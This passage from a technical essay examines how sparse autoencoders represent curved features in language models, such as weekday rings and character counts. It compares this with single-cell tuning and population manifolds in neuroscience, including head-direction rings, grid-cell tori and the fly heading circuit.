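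Gupta and colleagues reduced this problem by using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Weekday names have only about 2% of the next-token probability after these sentences, compared with 74% after the arithmetic questions Wurgaft and colleagues used. When Gupta and colleagues also excluded weekday names from the output, the sevenfold pattern became weaker but didn't disappear, so the need to name a day explains only part of it.

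The number of atoms looks like another way to tell the readings apart. Suppose points fill a circle evenly and an SAE uses only one of $n$ evenly spaced atoms at a time. With the best scaling, the average share of the squared length that it misses is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

When the points vary continuously, the reconstruction error is 6.4% with seven atoms, 1.7% with fourteen and 0.4% with twenty-eight, so each doubling cuts it to about a quarter. If the points sit at only seven places, seven atoms reconstruct them perfectly and adding more doesn't help. A larger dictionary should therefore use more atoms for a continuous variable.

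For the character count, however, Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned atoms with very similar ranges. They call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. Two other explanations seem plausible. One is that two atoms active together can cover the counts between them, which reduces the need for finer atoms. The other is that Haiku's count is imprecise (probes on the activations after layer 1 are typically off by about five characters), so finer atoms would have little extra detail to capture.

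Some atoms did split, but by line width. Of three atoms that covered counts of about 20 to 45, one was active at all widths, one was more active for wide lines, and one was more active for counts close to the end of the line. A stable number of atoms is therefore poor evidence that the underlying values are discrete.

### Words and concepts without an order

There are good general reasons to expect discrete features in language models. Tokens are discrete, and much of what a model has to track comes as separate items, such as people, countries and programming languages, often with no natural order.

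Even standard determinables can lack an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or a hexagon, or whether the smell of pine is closer to rose or to violet. Without distances between the values, we have no reason to expect their representations to form a ring or a curve. Some determinates can also occur together, as when a sauce is both sweet and sour. Separate directions are the obvious way to represent properties like these, because a single variable would impose structure that they don't have.

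Weekdays fall between discrete properties and values of a continuous variable. Their order clearly affects Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Wurgaft and colleagues found that when the model answers a weekday question, most of the probability it doesn't give to the right day goes to the neighbouring days, so its output probabilities form a ring of their own. Distances along this ring correlate at 0.99 with distances along the curve of activations, but also at 0.89 with straight-line distances between activations. For ages, the same correlations are 0.999 and 0.36, so the curve matters much more for a variable with many values.

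One variable with seven values fits both this graded similarity and the empty gaps that Gupta and colleagues found. It should count as one feature rather than seven if later layers apply a single operation to all the days. *Arithmetic in the Wild* suggests that Llama has such an operation for calendar sums, but that the operation works on numbers instead of the ring.

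## How sparse dictionaries encode a curved structure

Each atom in an SAE's dictionary is one direction, so a variable that a network represents on a curve, such as the day of the week or a character count, has to appear as several atoms. The number of atoms and what each one responds to depend on the SAE as well as on the curve.

### A circle rebuilt from atoms

Suppose again that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and that an SAE uses one of several evenly spaced atoms at a time. For a point at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest atom, the best activity is $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. Averaging this error around the circle gives the earlier formula for the share of the variance that the SAE misses, which is about 18% with four atoms, 5% with eight and 1.3% with sixteen. Adding atoms improves the reconstruction without revealing any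 new structure. A researcher who labelled the sixteen atoms one by one would report sixteen features, each covering a stretch of the same circle.

With two neighbouring atoms active, the error disappears. If the atoms are $\delta$ apart, a point at an angle $\theta$ past one of them is exactly

$$\frac{\sin(\delta-\theta)}{\sin\delta}\,\mathbf{d}_1+\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\delta}\,\mathbf{d}_2.$$

With eight atoms, for example, activities of 0.71 and 0.37 rebuild the point at 15°. Four atoms already give a perfect reconstruction, so adding more looks pointless. But the standard SAE loss also penalizes the total activity, which keeps falling as the atoms get closer together:

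| Atoms on the circle | Variance missed with one atom active | Average total activity with two atoms active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |

These savings are small, but training can still achieve them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added atoms, and the SAEs used dozens of atoms for the circle before the loss levelled off.

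### Capture, shattering and dilution

Real activations represent many things at once. Bhalla and colleagues therefore model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds that matter for this input, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position to a vector. If every manifold is a ray, this is the ordinary sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues say they are "not making a normative claim" that networks satisfy this model. They use it because it lets them say exactly what an SAE might do with a manifold:

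- Capture: one small group of atoms spans the flat subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group rebuilds every point. It needs no more atoms than the subspace has dimensions.
- Shattering: the atoms divide the manifold between them, with one or very few active in each region.
- Dilution: several overlapping atoms are active in each region, and the set changes gradually along the manifold. No small group accounts for the whole.

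Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. An SAE can reconstruct activations well in all three cases, so low reconstruction error doesn't show which one applies.

This definition of capture is a little too strict for an ordinary SAE. Activities can't be negative, so two perpendicular atoms can reconstruct only a quarter of a circle centred on zero. An SAE might reasonably use twice as many atoms as there are dimensions, one for each direction along each axis.

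Bhalla and colleagues prove that good reconstruction leads to capture if the right atoms exist and no two atoms in the dictionary are too similar. For a flat circle, the cosine similarity between any two atoms must be below 1/3, which puts them more than 70° apart. For a curve in six dimensions, the limit is 1/11. A dictionary that has begun to tile a circle breaks this condition, and the proof assumes an idealized encoder. The theorem therefore shows that capture is possible, but not that training leads to it.

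They then tested SAEs on artificial data built from known shapes. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, made six versions of each, and put the 48 shapes in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from four shapes. The SAEs had 512 atoms and could use between 3 and 25 at a time. Unrelated shapes shared atoms when few could be active, and each shape accumulated redundant atoms when many could.

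The dictionaries captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active atoms, though the best number isn't clear. Reconstruction from small groups peaked at about four active atoms, but the groups separated most cleanly at around 8 to 16. The higher range seems more plausible, since four shapes together span about ten dimensions on average. The data were also less crowded than a real network's activations are thought to be. By my count, the 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, which just fits into the 128 available.

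Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. They wrote or collected texts that vary mainly in one property, such as a colour, a temperature, an age, a year or a weekday. For each property, they added atoms one by one, each time choosing the atom that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over properties and SAE types, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, then levelled off. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

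The extra atoms may not all represent the curve, though. The experimenters knew what each shape contributed to the sum in the artificial data, but nobody knows this for Llama. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day, which Gupta and colleagues found in directions outside the weekday plane, so some atoms may represent the time.

The atoms for years don't all tile the curve either. Most of the SAEs learned some atoms for the decade and others for the last digit. A last-digit atom becomes active once every ten years, so it covers many separate places along the curve instead of one region. It looks more like a feature in its own right, similar to the circle with period 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers.

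### Finding atoms that belong together

If a dictionary spreads a curve over many atoms, a researcher has to work out which atoms belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. This method splits a circle that is sparsely tiled. It also fails under capture, because the atoms that span a subspace can be at right angles to each other.

Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which atoms are active together. They record each atom as $s_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

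$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often atom $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between atoms $i$ and $j$ after the model accounts for all the others. Under capture, the couplings within a group are mostly positive because the atoms are active together. Under shattering, they are mostly negative because when one atom is active, the rest are not. Under dilution, they are mixed.

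They compared five ways of measuring similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The three groups separated most cleanly under Ising couplings and under a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. This supports grouping atoms by which ones are active together rather than by direction, but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

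When applied to a full dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution" and present the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

### Whether curves use up the dictionary

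Tiling could also skew which features a larger SAE learns. If extra atoms on a common curve lower the loss more than atoms for rare features would, training will tend to place them on the curve.

Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of dividing $N$ atoms among features. The $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it is given $n$ atoms. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many atoms yield only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned just 3 million features.

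They say they don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. The answer depends partly on the shape of real manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and these spheres took up at least 10,000 atoms. But when the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension.

A likely reason is that tiling relies on thresholds. On a circle of radius 1, an atom that is active only when its dot product with the activation exceeds 0.9 covers 26° on either side of its direction. At radius 2 it covers 63°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. No threshold gives the atom a fixed region if intensity varies. Engels and colleagues found such variation in GPT-2's weekday circle, where intensity sets the radius, so the harmful regime may be uncommon.

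The evidence about $\alpha$ is weaker than it looks. Michaud and colleagues measured how often atoms are active in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, and they suggest from this that $\alpha$ is 0.5 to 0.7. In their own model, however, the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these figures would make $\alpha$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. They also found few Gemma Scope atoms that pointed in nearly the same direction as another atom. In the SAE they examined more closely, every such atom had a neighbour that was never active in over 250 million tokens, so the pair wasn't tiling a curved structure.

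The number of atoms that encode Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count fits an early plateau. Ten atoms encode a curve in six dimensions, which is close to two per dimension, and larger dictionaries didn't divide the curve much more finely. But each of these atoms responds to a local range of counts, whereas the atoms in the toy experiments probably formed a set of axes.

### The geometry each SAE assumes

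The type of SAE also affects how a curve is divided. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares where in activation space an atom can be active in three common types. In a ReLU SAE, each atom is active on one side of a flat boundary, as it is in a JumpReLU SAE, which sets activities below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Both types therefore work best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activities, so whether an atom is active depends on the other atoms, and the region where it is active depends mainly on angle. It also uses the same number of atoms for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

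In a two-dimensional test with clusters at different distances from the origin, ReLU and JumpReLU atoms isolated an outer cluster perfectly. But they never scored above 0.5 on F1, a detection measure where 1 is perfect, for a cluster nearer the origin that no flat boundary could separate from the rest. In another test, with five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

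Bhalla and colleagues coloured each point in the space around Llama's weekday activations by its most active SAE atom. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while ReLU SAEs divided it with flat boundaries. The activations came from the same model, so the shape of an atom's region depends partly on the SAE.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each atom is a point instead of a direction. The atoms' activities depend on the activation's distance from these points and always add up to 1. SpaDE scored a perfect 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test, and its best atoms were also the most specific on image-model activations. However, Hindupur and colleagues tested only mutually exclusive concepts and don't claim that SpaDE is always the best choice.

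SpaDE does badly when concepts combine. Bhalla and colleagues report that it explained only about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations, while most of their other SAEs explained around 85% or more. They also prove that a dictionary of points can't separate manifolds that a network adds together, because each point stands for a whole combination. Covering every pairing of a weekday with a month would take 84 points but only 19 directions.

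### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Researchers have found that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different atoms, and that steering with a single atom often works poorly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds help explain both problems.

The argument about instability is that a manifold has many equally good tilings. Turning all the atoms on a circle by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so two training runs could settle on different sets. But on a flat circle the sets can't differ by much. With eight atoms, the largest possible mismatch is 22.5°, so each atom in one set has a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with its nearest counterpart in the other. With more atoms, the match is even closer. If two runs produce atoms with no close counterpart, the cause must be something else, such as a manifold that spans more dimensions.

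Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs for Llama. The atoms' directions matched poorly, as did their activities on random text, but their activities on points from a single manifold matched well. This suggests that the SAEs preserve the same geometry with different atoms. It doesn't show that curvature caused the differences, because any SAEs that reconstruct the same few-dimensional set well should give its points a similar arrangement. They also compared SAEs of different designs, not repeated runs of one design.

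Several other explanations don't involve curves:

- Atoms may drift away from the data. Hindupur and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of instability, and SpaDE's training penalty is meant to keep atoms close to the activations.
- Dictionaries of different sizes may describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give the example of an atom for "scientist" that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the dictionary grows. This can't explain differences between dictionaries of the same size.
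- An SAE may learn atoms for combinations, such as Smith's red circles and blue squares, and different runs may combine different properties.
- Training may leave duplicate or inactive atoms, as Michaud and colleagues found.

To test directly whether manifolds cause the instability, one could train the same SAE several times and check whether the unstable atoms are mostly those that respond to weekdays, years and other concepts known to be represented along curves. If atoms for properties such as "in French" are just as unstable, manifolds aren't the main cause. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in a small dictionary had matches in every larger one, which also limits how much instability there is to explain, at least in the text-embedding models they studied.

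The argument about steering is more convincing. If an atom covers one stretch of a curve, adding it to an activation from another stretch moves the activation off the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments support this, since following the curve changed Llama's answers more smoothly than following a straight line. But they compared paths between average activations and didn't test single atoms against groups of atoms. Steering can also fail for simpler reasons. The atom may detect a property that later layers don't read from that direction, other atoms may still carry the old value, or the push may be strong enough to disrupt the model whatever its direction. Only curvature would explain single atoms steering worse for weekdays than for a property with no curve.

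### Dictionaries built for curves

Another response is to build dictionaries whose entries can cover more than one dimension. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) introduced one such design, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed it further. Each entry is a symmetric matrix $W_i$ instead of a direction, and its activity is a quadratic function of the activation:

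$$z_i = \mathbf{x}^{\top}W_i\,\mathbf{x}.$$

A circle in the plane of two perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ can be represented by a single entry, $W = \mathbf{d}_1\mathbf{d}_1^{\top} + \mathbf{d}_2\mathbf{d}_2^{\top}$, where an SAE would need several atoms. The entry's activity is $(\mathbf{d}_1\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 + (\mathbf{d}_2\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$, the squared length of the part of $\mathbf{x}$ in that plane, which is the same everywhere on the circle. The autoencoder reconstructs $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}$, the table of all products of two coordinates, so it can't distinguish $\mathbf{x}$ from $-\mathbf{x}$.

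The entry identifies the plane but not the circle, because it would respond in the same way to seven separate clusters at that distance from the centre, or to two unrelated features that share the plane. To see the shape, Dooms and colleagues project activations into the subspace that an entry picks out and plot them. They describe four common patterns in the small language model Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), including cones and separate clusters. Only one of the four is a smooth transition between meanings, where, for example, the word "drug" lies between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

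Dooms and colleagues compared three versions of a sparse dictionary. Atomic entries respond to a single direction, composite entries combine a few directions, and quadratic entries have no such limit. Across the layers they tested, the quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest. They take this as evidence that multidimensional structure is common in the model. But each version is a more flexible form of the one before it, so we would expect roughly this order even if many of the extra dimensions meant nothing. A fairer test would give all three the same number of adjustable parameters and check whether the composite version still had lower error than the atomic one.

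The number of dimensions an entry uses also depends on the version. In layer 18, about five dimensions were enough to describe most composite entries, and many needed only one. The quadratic entries used far more, and Dooms and colleagues conclude that low-dimensional structure "does not emerge unless explicitly required". This is a reason not to treat the composite entries directly as the model's own units, because the limit on combining directions helped produce them.

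Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the level of detail a network acquires in training from the level an analysis tool imposes through settings such as dictionary size and sparsity. A better fit may mean that the tool now matches the network's level of detail, or only that the tool has become more flexible.

Agreement between dictionaries is somewhat better evidence. When Dooms and colleagues changed only the sparsity penalty, individual entries agreed by 15–50%, but the overall subspace agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. The subspace is therefore more likely than any single entry to be a property of the activations. But later layers might not use a subspace even if it is stable. Dooms and colleagues treat their hypotheses about representation as working assumptions, "not as empirical claims", and they leave it to future work to remove entries and measure the effect on the model.

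## Single-cell tuning and population manifolds in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether to describe the brain through single cells or through patterns across many cells. The argument resembles the one about atoms and curves, and experiments on a few brain circuits have shown how the single-cell and population descriptions fit together.

### Feature detectors and cell assemblies

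In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern of light in space and time. Barlow called this "feature extraction" in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel similarly found that many cells in the visual cortex of cats fire most when the animal sees an edge or bar at a particular angle.

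Barlow's 1972 paper *Single Units and Sensation* generalized such findings into five "dogmas". One is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Others are that each high-level neuron stands for something about as complex as a word can express, and that faster firing means greater certainty that this thing is present. These claims are close to the linear sparse feature picture, except that they are about cells instead of directions.

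The rival view goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that the brain works with cell assemblies. *A Review of Cell Assemblies* (Huyck and Passmore) defines an assembly as a relatively small set of connected neurons that forms through learning and can stay active without outside stimulation. *Barlow versus Hebb* (Eichenbaum, 2018) asks when it is time to give up feature detectors and treat the assembly as the unit of cognition. Eichenbaum's main evidence is that neurons in several higher brain areas respond to mixtures of properties, and that their responses depend on the task's demands.

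### Two descriptions of the same data

A tuning curve gives a cell's average firing rate for each value of some variable. For cells in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, the curve for the direction $\theta$ of an arm movement is roughly a cosine:

$$r_i(\theta) = b + a\cos(\theta - \theta_i).$$

Here $b$ is the cell's average rate, $a$ is the size of the variation, and $\theta_i$ is the cell's preferred direction, at which it fires fastest. Take three cells with preferred directions of 0°, 120° and 240°, and set $a$ and $b$ to 10 spikes per second. Their rates are:

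| Direction | Cell A (0°) | Cell B (120°) | Cell C (240°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 60° | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 120° | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 180° | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 240° | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 300° | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Each column is a tuning curve, and each row is a point in a space with one axis per cell. The rates in every row add up to 30, so the points lie in a plane. They are also all 12.2 from the point (10, 10, 10), so they lie on a circle. The directions in between fill in the rest of the circle. The same table can therefore be described as three tuned cells or as a ring.

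Cell A fires at 15 spikes per second for both 60° and 300°, so its rate alone can't distinguish them. To read the direction from all the cells, give each one an arrow $\mathbf{c}_i$ of length 1 in its preferred direction, multiply the arrow by how far the cell's rate is above or below average, and add up the results:

$$\mathbf{p} = \sum_i (r_i - b)\,\mathbf{c}_i.$$

For the second row, the multipliers are 5, 5 and −10. The sum is (7.5, 13.0), which points to 60°, although no cell has that preferred direction. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) applied this method to motor cortex cells in monkeys reaching in different directions. Each cell was only broadly tuned, but the summed arrow pointed close to the direction of the monkey's reach. The method is a linear readout of two coordinates, like the probe that finds the weekday circle in a language model.

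Many cells have narrower tuning curves than a cosine. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, give the example of cells in the primary visual cortex with bell-shaped curves for the angle of a stimulus. A simple formula for such a bump is

$$r_i(\theta) = b + a\,e^{-d(\theta,\theta_i)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $d$ is the shorter angle between $\theta$ and $\theta_i$, $\sigma$ sets the width, and $b$ is now the rate far from the preferred angle. The activity of a population of such cells still forms a ring, but the ring bends out of its plane for the same reason that the months do in a language model. If many evenly spaced cells have bumps 60° wide at half their height, the first two principal components hold only 55% of the variance between angles. Six components hold 97%. A single angle can therefore take up several dimensions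 even when every cell has a simple tuning curve.

If the tuning curves cover all angles, the average responses must form a ring, so finding one adds nothing to what the tuning curves already show. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* confirms that tuning curves can also be recovered from the ring. In mice, cells' tuning curves for position on the ring matched those for the animal's real heading. The population description becomes more informative than the tuning curves when there is no external variable to compare the cells with, as during sleep.

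### The heading ring in sleeping mice

Each head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Langdon and colleagues describe recordings of these cells from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the mouse brain. The experimenters included every cell they recorded, whatever its tuning. They counted spikes in windows of roughly 100 milliseconds, so each window gave one point with one coordinate per cell.

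Without using any measurement of the head, they found that the points formed a ring. They fitted a closed curve to it, and position along the curve closely matched the direction of the mouse's head. In one waking session, this position accounted for about 94% of the covariation between cells, compared with 75% for the measured head direction. They suggest that the ring tracks the mouse's internal estimate of its heading, which can differ from the true heading. Errors in measuring the head may also explain part of the gap between the two percentages. The animals were foraging freely, so their behaviour varied in at least five ways (two for location, plus heading, speed and turning speed), but the activity of these cells varied mainly along one dimension.

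During REM sleep the points formed essentially the same ring. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports a ring in both states from a separate analysis. Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues had already found in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense* that head-direction cells keep their pattern of correlations during sleep. If each cell followed only its own sensory input, the cells would have no obvious reason to stay coordinated once that input stopped. The ring in sleep is therefore evidence that something inside the brain coordinates them, though the recordings can't show whether the mechanism lies in the thalamus or involves other areas.

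In non-REM sleep, the ring became a cone. The angle around the cone still represented heading, and the distance from the tip followed the overall firing rate. GPT-2's weekday activations have much the same shape.

### The torus of grid cells

Each grid cell in a rat's brain fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular grid. The cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the grids have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. If the rat moves by exactly one grid spacing along either of two axes, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's activity therefore depends on two circular variables, so its activity patterns form a torus, like the surface of a doughnut.

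Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 7,671 units (mostly single neurons) in three rats and identified six modules. They reduced each module's activity to six dimensions and then looked for holes:

1. Place a small ball around every data point.
2. Enlarge all the balls together until they merge.
3. Record which holes appear in the merged shape and how long each lasts before it fills in.

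A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed these four features, and each lasted longer than any feature in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. An open arch, like those PCA produces from smooth data, would fail this test because it has no closed loop.

Nearly every cell was active at a single place on the torus, so the cells had simple tuning curves when Gardner and colleagues plotted their firing against position on the torus. In an open arena, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than the rat's position in the room did for five of the six modules. The torus also persisted when the rats ran on a wagon-wheel track, which distorted the grids. On average, a cell's place on the torus moved by 31.5°, compared with 135.8° when the researchers shuffled the cells. They found the torus in five of the six modules during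 REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The module that lacked it in both states had only 72 cells, which may have been too few.

di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, add a complication. Using real data and a simple model, they found that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus. Its presence in a recording may therefore depend on shared rhythms as well as on how each cell's firing varies with location.

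### Writing a new heading into a fly's brain

None of these experiments changed the activity itself, but Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) did so in fruit flies, in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*. The fly has a set of heading neurons, called E-PG neurons, physically arranged in a ring. At any moment one patch of the ring, about 90° wide, is active, and it moves around the ring as the fly turns relative to what it sees.

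Kim and colleagues used a laser to activate a small part of the ring in flies that were held in place while flying in a virtual arena. As a new patch of activity formed there, the old patch faded away. After the laser was turned off, the new patch settled at a normal strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or slowly drifted. When they stimulated two places at once, they could always suppress the patch at one by increasing the laser power at the other. This suggests that parts of the ring inhibit each other, so that the circuit keeps only one heading at a time.

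They also compared two explanations of the drift. In darkness, the patch moved gradually through neighbouring positions, as expected from a ring attractor, a circuit that can hold any position on a ring and move smoothly between them. If the parts of the ring only competed with each other and the strongest won, the patch should sometimes have vanished and reappeared at a random distant position. The intermediate positions therefore seem to be usable values, unlike the gaps between weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B.

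The intervention had no significant effect on the fly's behaviour, so it shows that these neurons help maintain the heading but not that the fly steers by it. By contrast, most experiments that moved a point on a language model's weekday circle changed the model's answer but showed less about how the network maintains or computes the value.

The fly's wiring fills part of this gap. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes another group of neurons, P-EN, whose connections back to the ring are shifted clockwise on one side of the brain and counterclockwise on the other. More activity on one side can therefore push the patch around the ring. Langdon and colleagues recount that researchers later reconstructed the connections cell by cell and found the pattern that ring attractor models had predicted two decades earlier. The same shift applies wherever the patch is, like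 the rotation in Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads.

### Cells without a simple label

The ring and the tuned cells are equally easy to describe in the fly, but cells in other brain areas are much harder to label. According to Langdon and colleagues, only 5–10% of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and memory, stay steadily active while an animal holds something in working memory. The others vary in complicated ways over time, and many respond to combinations of task variables (mixed selectivity).

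Such mixing can be useful. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are each 0 or 1, and an animal should respond when exactly one of them is 1. If every cell's rate is a weighted sum of $u$ and $v$, no weighted sum of the cells can give the right answer. Adding a cell with rate $uv$ solves the problem, because

$$u + v - 2uv$$

equals 1 when exactly one of the variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. The extra cell has no label as simple as "$u$" or "$v$", but it gives the population a third dimension, which makes a linear readout possible.

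Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found evidence for this advantage in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task. They could still decode an aspect of the task from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it. The activity also had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. This is a correlation, though, and distraction might have caused both the mistakes and the drop in dimensions.

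In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) compare mixed selectivity with the mixed responses of single units in artificial networks. They trained pairs of toy networks on 64 known features, and the networks in each pair differed only in their random starting values. Both networks in a pair represented many of the same features but spread them across their units differently, and almost no unit had a close match in the other network. Comparing SAE atoms instead of units greatly improved the match for networks with 16 or 32 units but worsened it for those with 8.

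A unit's odd mixture of responses may therefore be an accident of training, even if the features behind it are not. However, the toy data contained only separate one-dimensional features, so the result can't show whether atoms would be the better description of something curved. Mixing by superposition adds features together, and a sparse dictionary can sometimes separate them. A response like $uv$ is instead a new function of the input, so an SAE might give it its own atom, which would stand for a combination, like the atom for red circles in Smith's example.

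### What a simple shape leaves open

Many laboratory tasks change only one or two variables. If an experimenter varies a single angle and averages the responses at each value, the averages can only form a curve, whatever else the neurons do. Researchers who plot a language model's activations for prompts that differ only in the month face the same limitation.

This can't explain every simple manifold, though. The mice with the heading ring were moving freely, and *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a two-dimensional torus in mice running on a wheel, a one-dimensional task. The torus's second dimension couldn't have come from the task, although such a simple task could have hidden other dimensions.

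But these findings don't show that brain activity in general is low-dimensional. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while the animals saw thousands of natural images. The variance of the $n$-th principal component fell only about as fast as $1/n$. If 2,800 components followed this rule exactly, the first ten would hold 34% of the variance and the first hundred 61%. This slow decline is compatible with rings and tori, because a brain area could represent many variables at once, each on its own low-dimensional manifold. But rings have been found mostly in circuits that specialise in navigation, so they are weak evidence about how many such variables the visual cortex represents or whether all of its activity divides into such manifolds.

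Different circuits can also produce the same manifold. Langdon and colleagues explain that a heading ring can arise from excitation between neighbouring cells or from a suitable pattern of inhibition. Inhibition may be the better explanation in rodents, since researchers haven't found strong connections between their head-direction cells. Two artificial recurrent networks trained on the same task can have similar low-dimensional activity but different connections. Single-cell maps can be ambiguous in the same way. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* describes a simulation in which differently shaped attractor networks produced grid maps that looked alike. Similarly, the shape of the month circle in Llama 3.1 8B didn't show how the model adds.

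### How far the comparison goes

The neuroscience results support the view that tuned units and manifolds are compatible descriptions. Bhalla and colleagues draw directly on this work when they describe SAE atoms that tile a curve and plot the atoms' tuning curves. Finding several atoms that each respond to one range of ages is not evidence against a single age variable, just as finding head-direction cells is not evidence against a single heading.

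The comparison is weaker on the question of which description is more real. A head-direction cell is a physical part of the circuit, although its tuning may change with the task, as Eichenbaum emphasises. An SAE atom comes from a fitting method, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity penalty can replace it with other atoms. The closest counterpart to a cell is a neuron in one of the network's MLP layers, and the residual stream has no such units. A curve in the residual stream doesn't depend on any dictionary, so it is easier to defend as a property of the network than an atom is, although the choice of prompts still affects what researchers see.

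Brains are also noisy and recurrent, with neurons influencing one another through loops of connections. Overlapping tuning curves help average out the noise, and the loops can maintain a heading signal in the dark or during sleep. A transformer computes each layer's activation at a token only once, so that layer can't pull a disturbed activation back to a curve, though later layers might partly correct it. A transformer therefore has no direct counterpart to the persistence of the brain's rings and tori during sleep, which is some of the best evidence for them.

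With an open model, however, an experimenter can record every activation, read every weight, repeat an input exactly and replace any part of the computation. In the heading study, by contrast, three of the mice contributed 37, 10 and 22 cells to one of the main analyses, from a region with several thousand. Neuroscientists often have to infer a circuit from a manifold because they can't see the connections. Interpretability researchers can usually check how later layers use a curve, so they have less reason to accept its shape as evidence of a mechanism.

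## Information carried by magnitude instead of direction

In GPT-2's cone of weekday activations, the distance from the tip carries information, but in a way that the linear picture allows. People use "magnitude" for three different things, and only one of them is a serious problem for linearity:

- Intensity is how far an activation extends along a feature's direction, like the radius of the weekday circle. Olah's scaling condition in his note for Anthropic is about this kind of size.
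- Vector length is the size of a whole vector, such as an activation or the remainder that an SAE leaves. It depends on all the active features at once. If two perpendicular features have intensities of 3 and 2, the activation has length $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$, and intensities of 2 and 3 give the same length.
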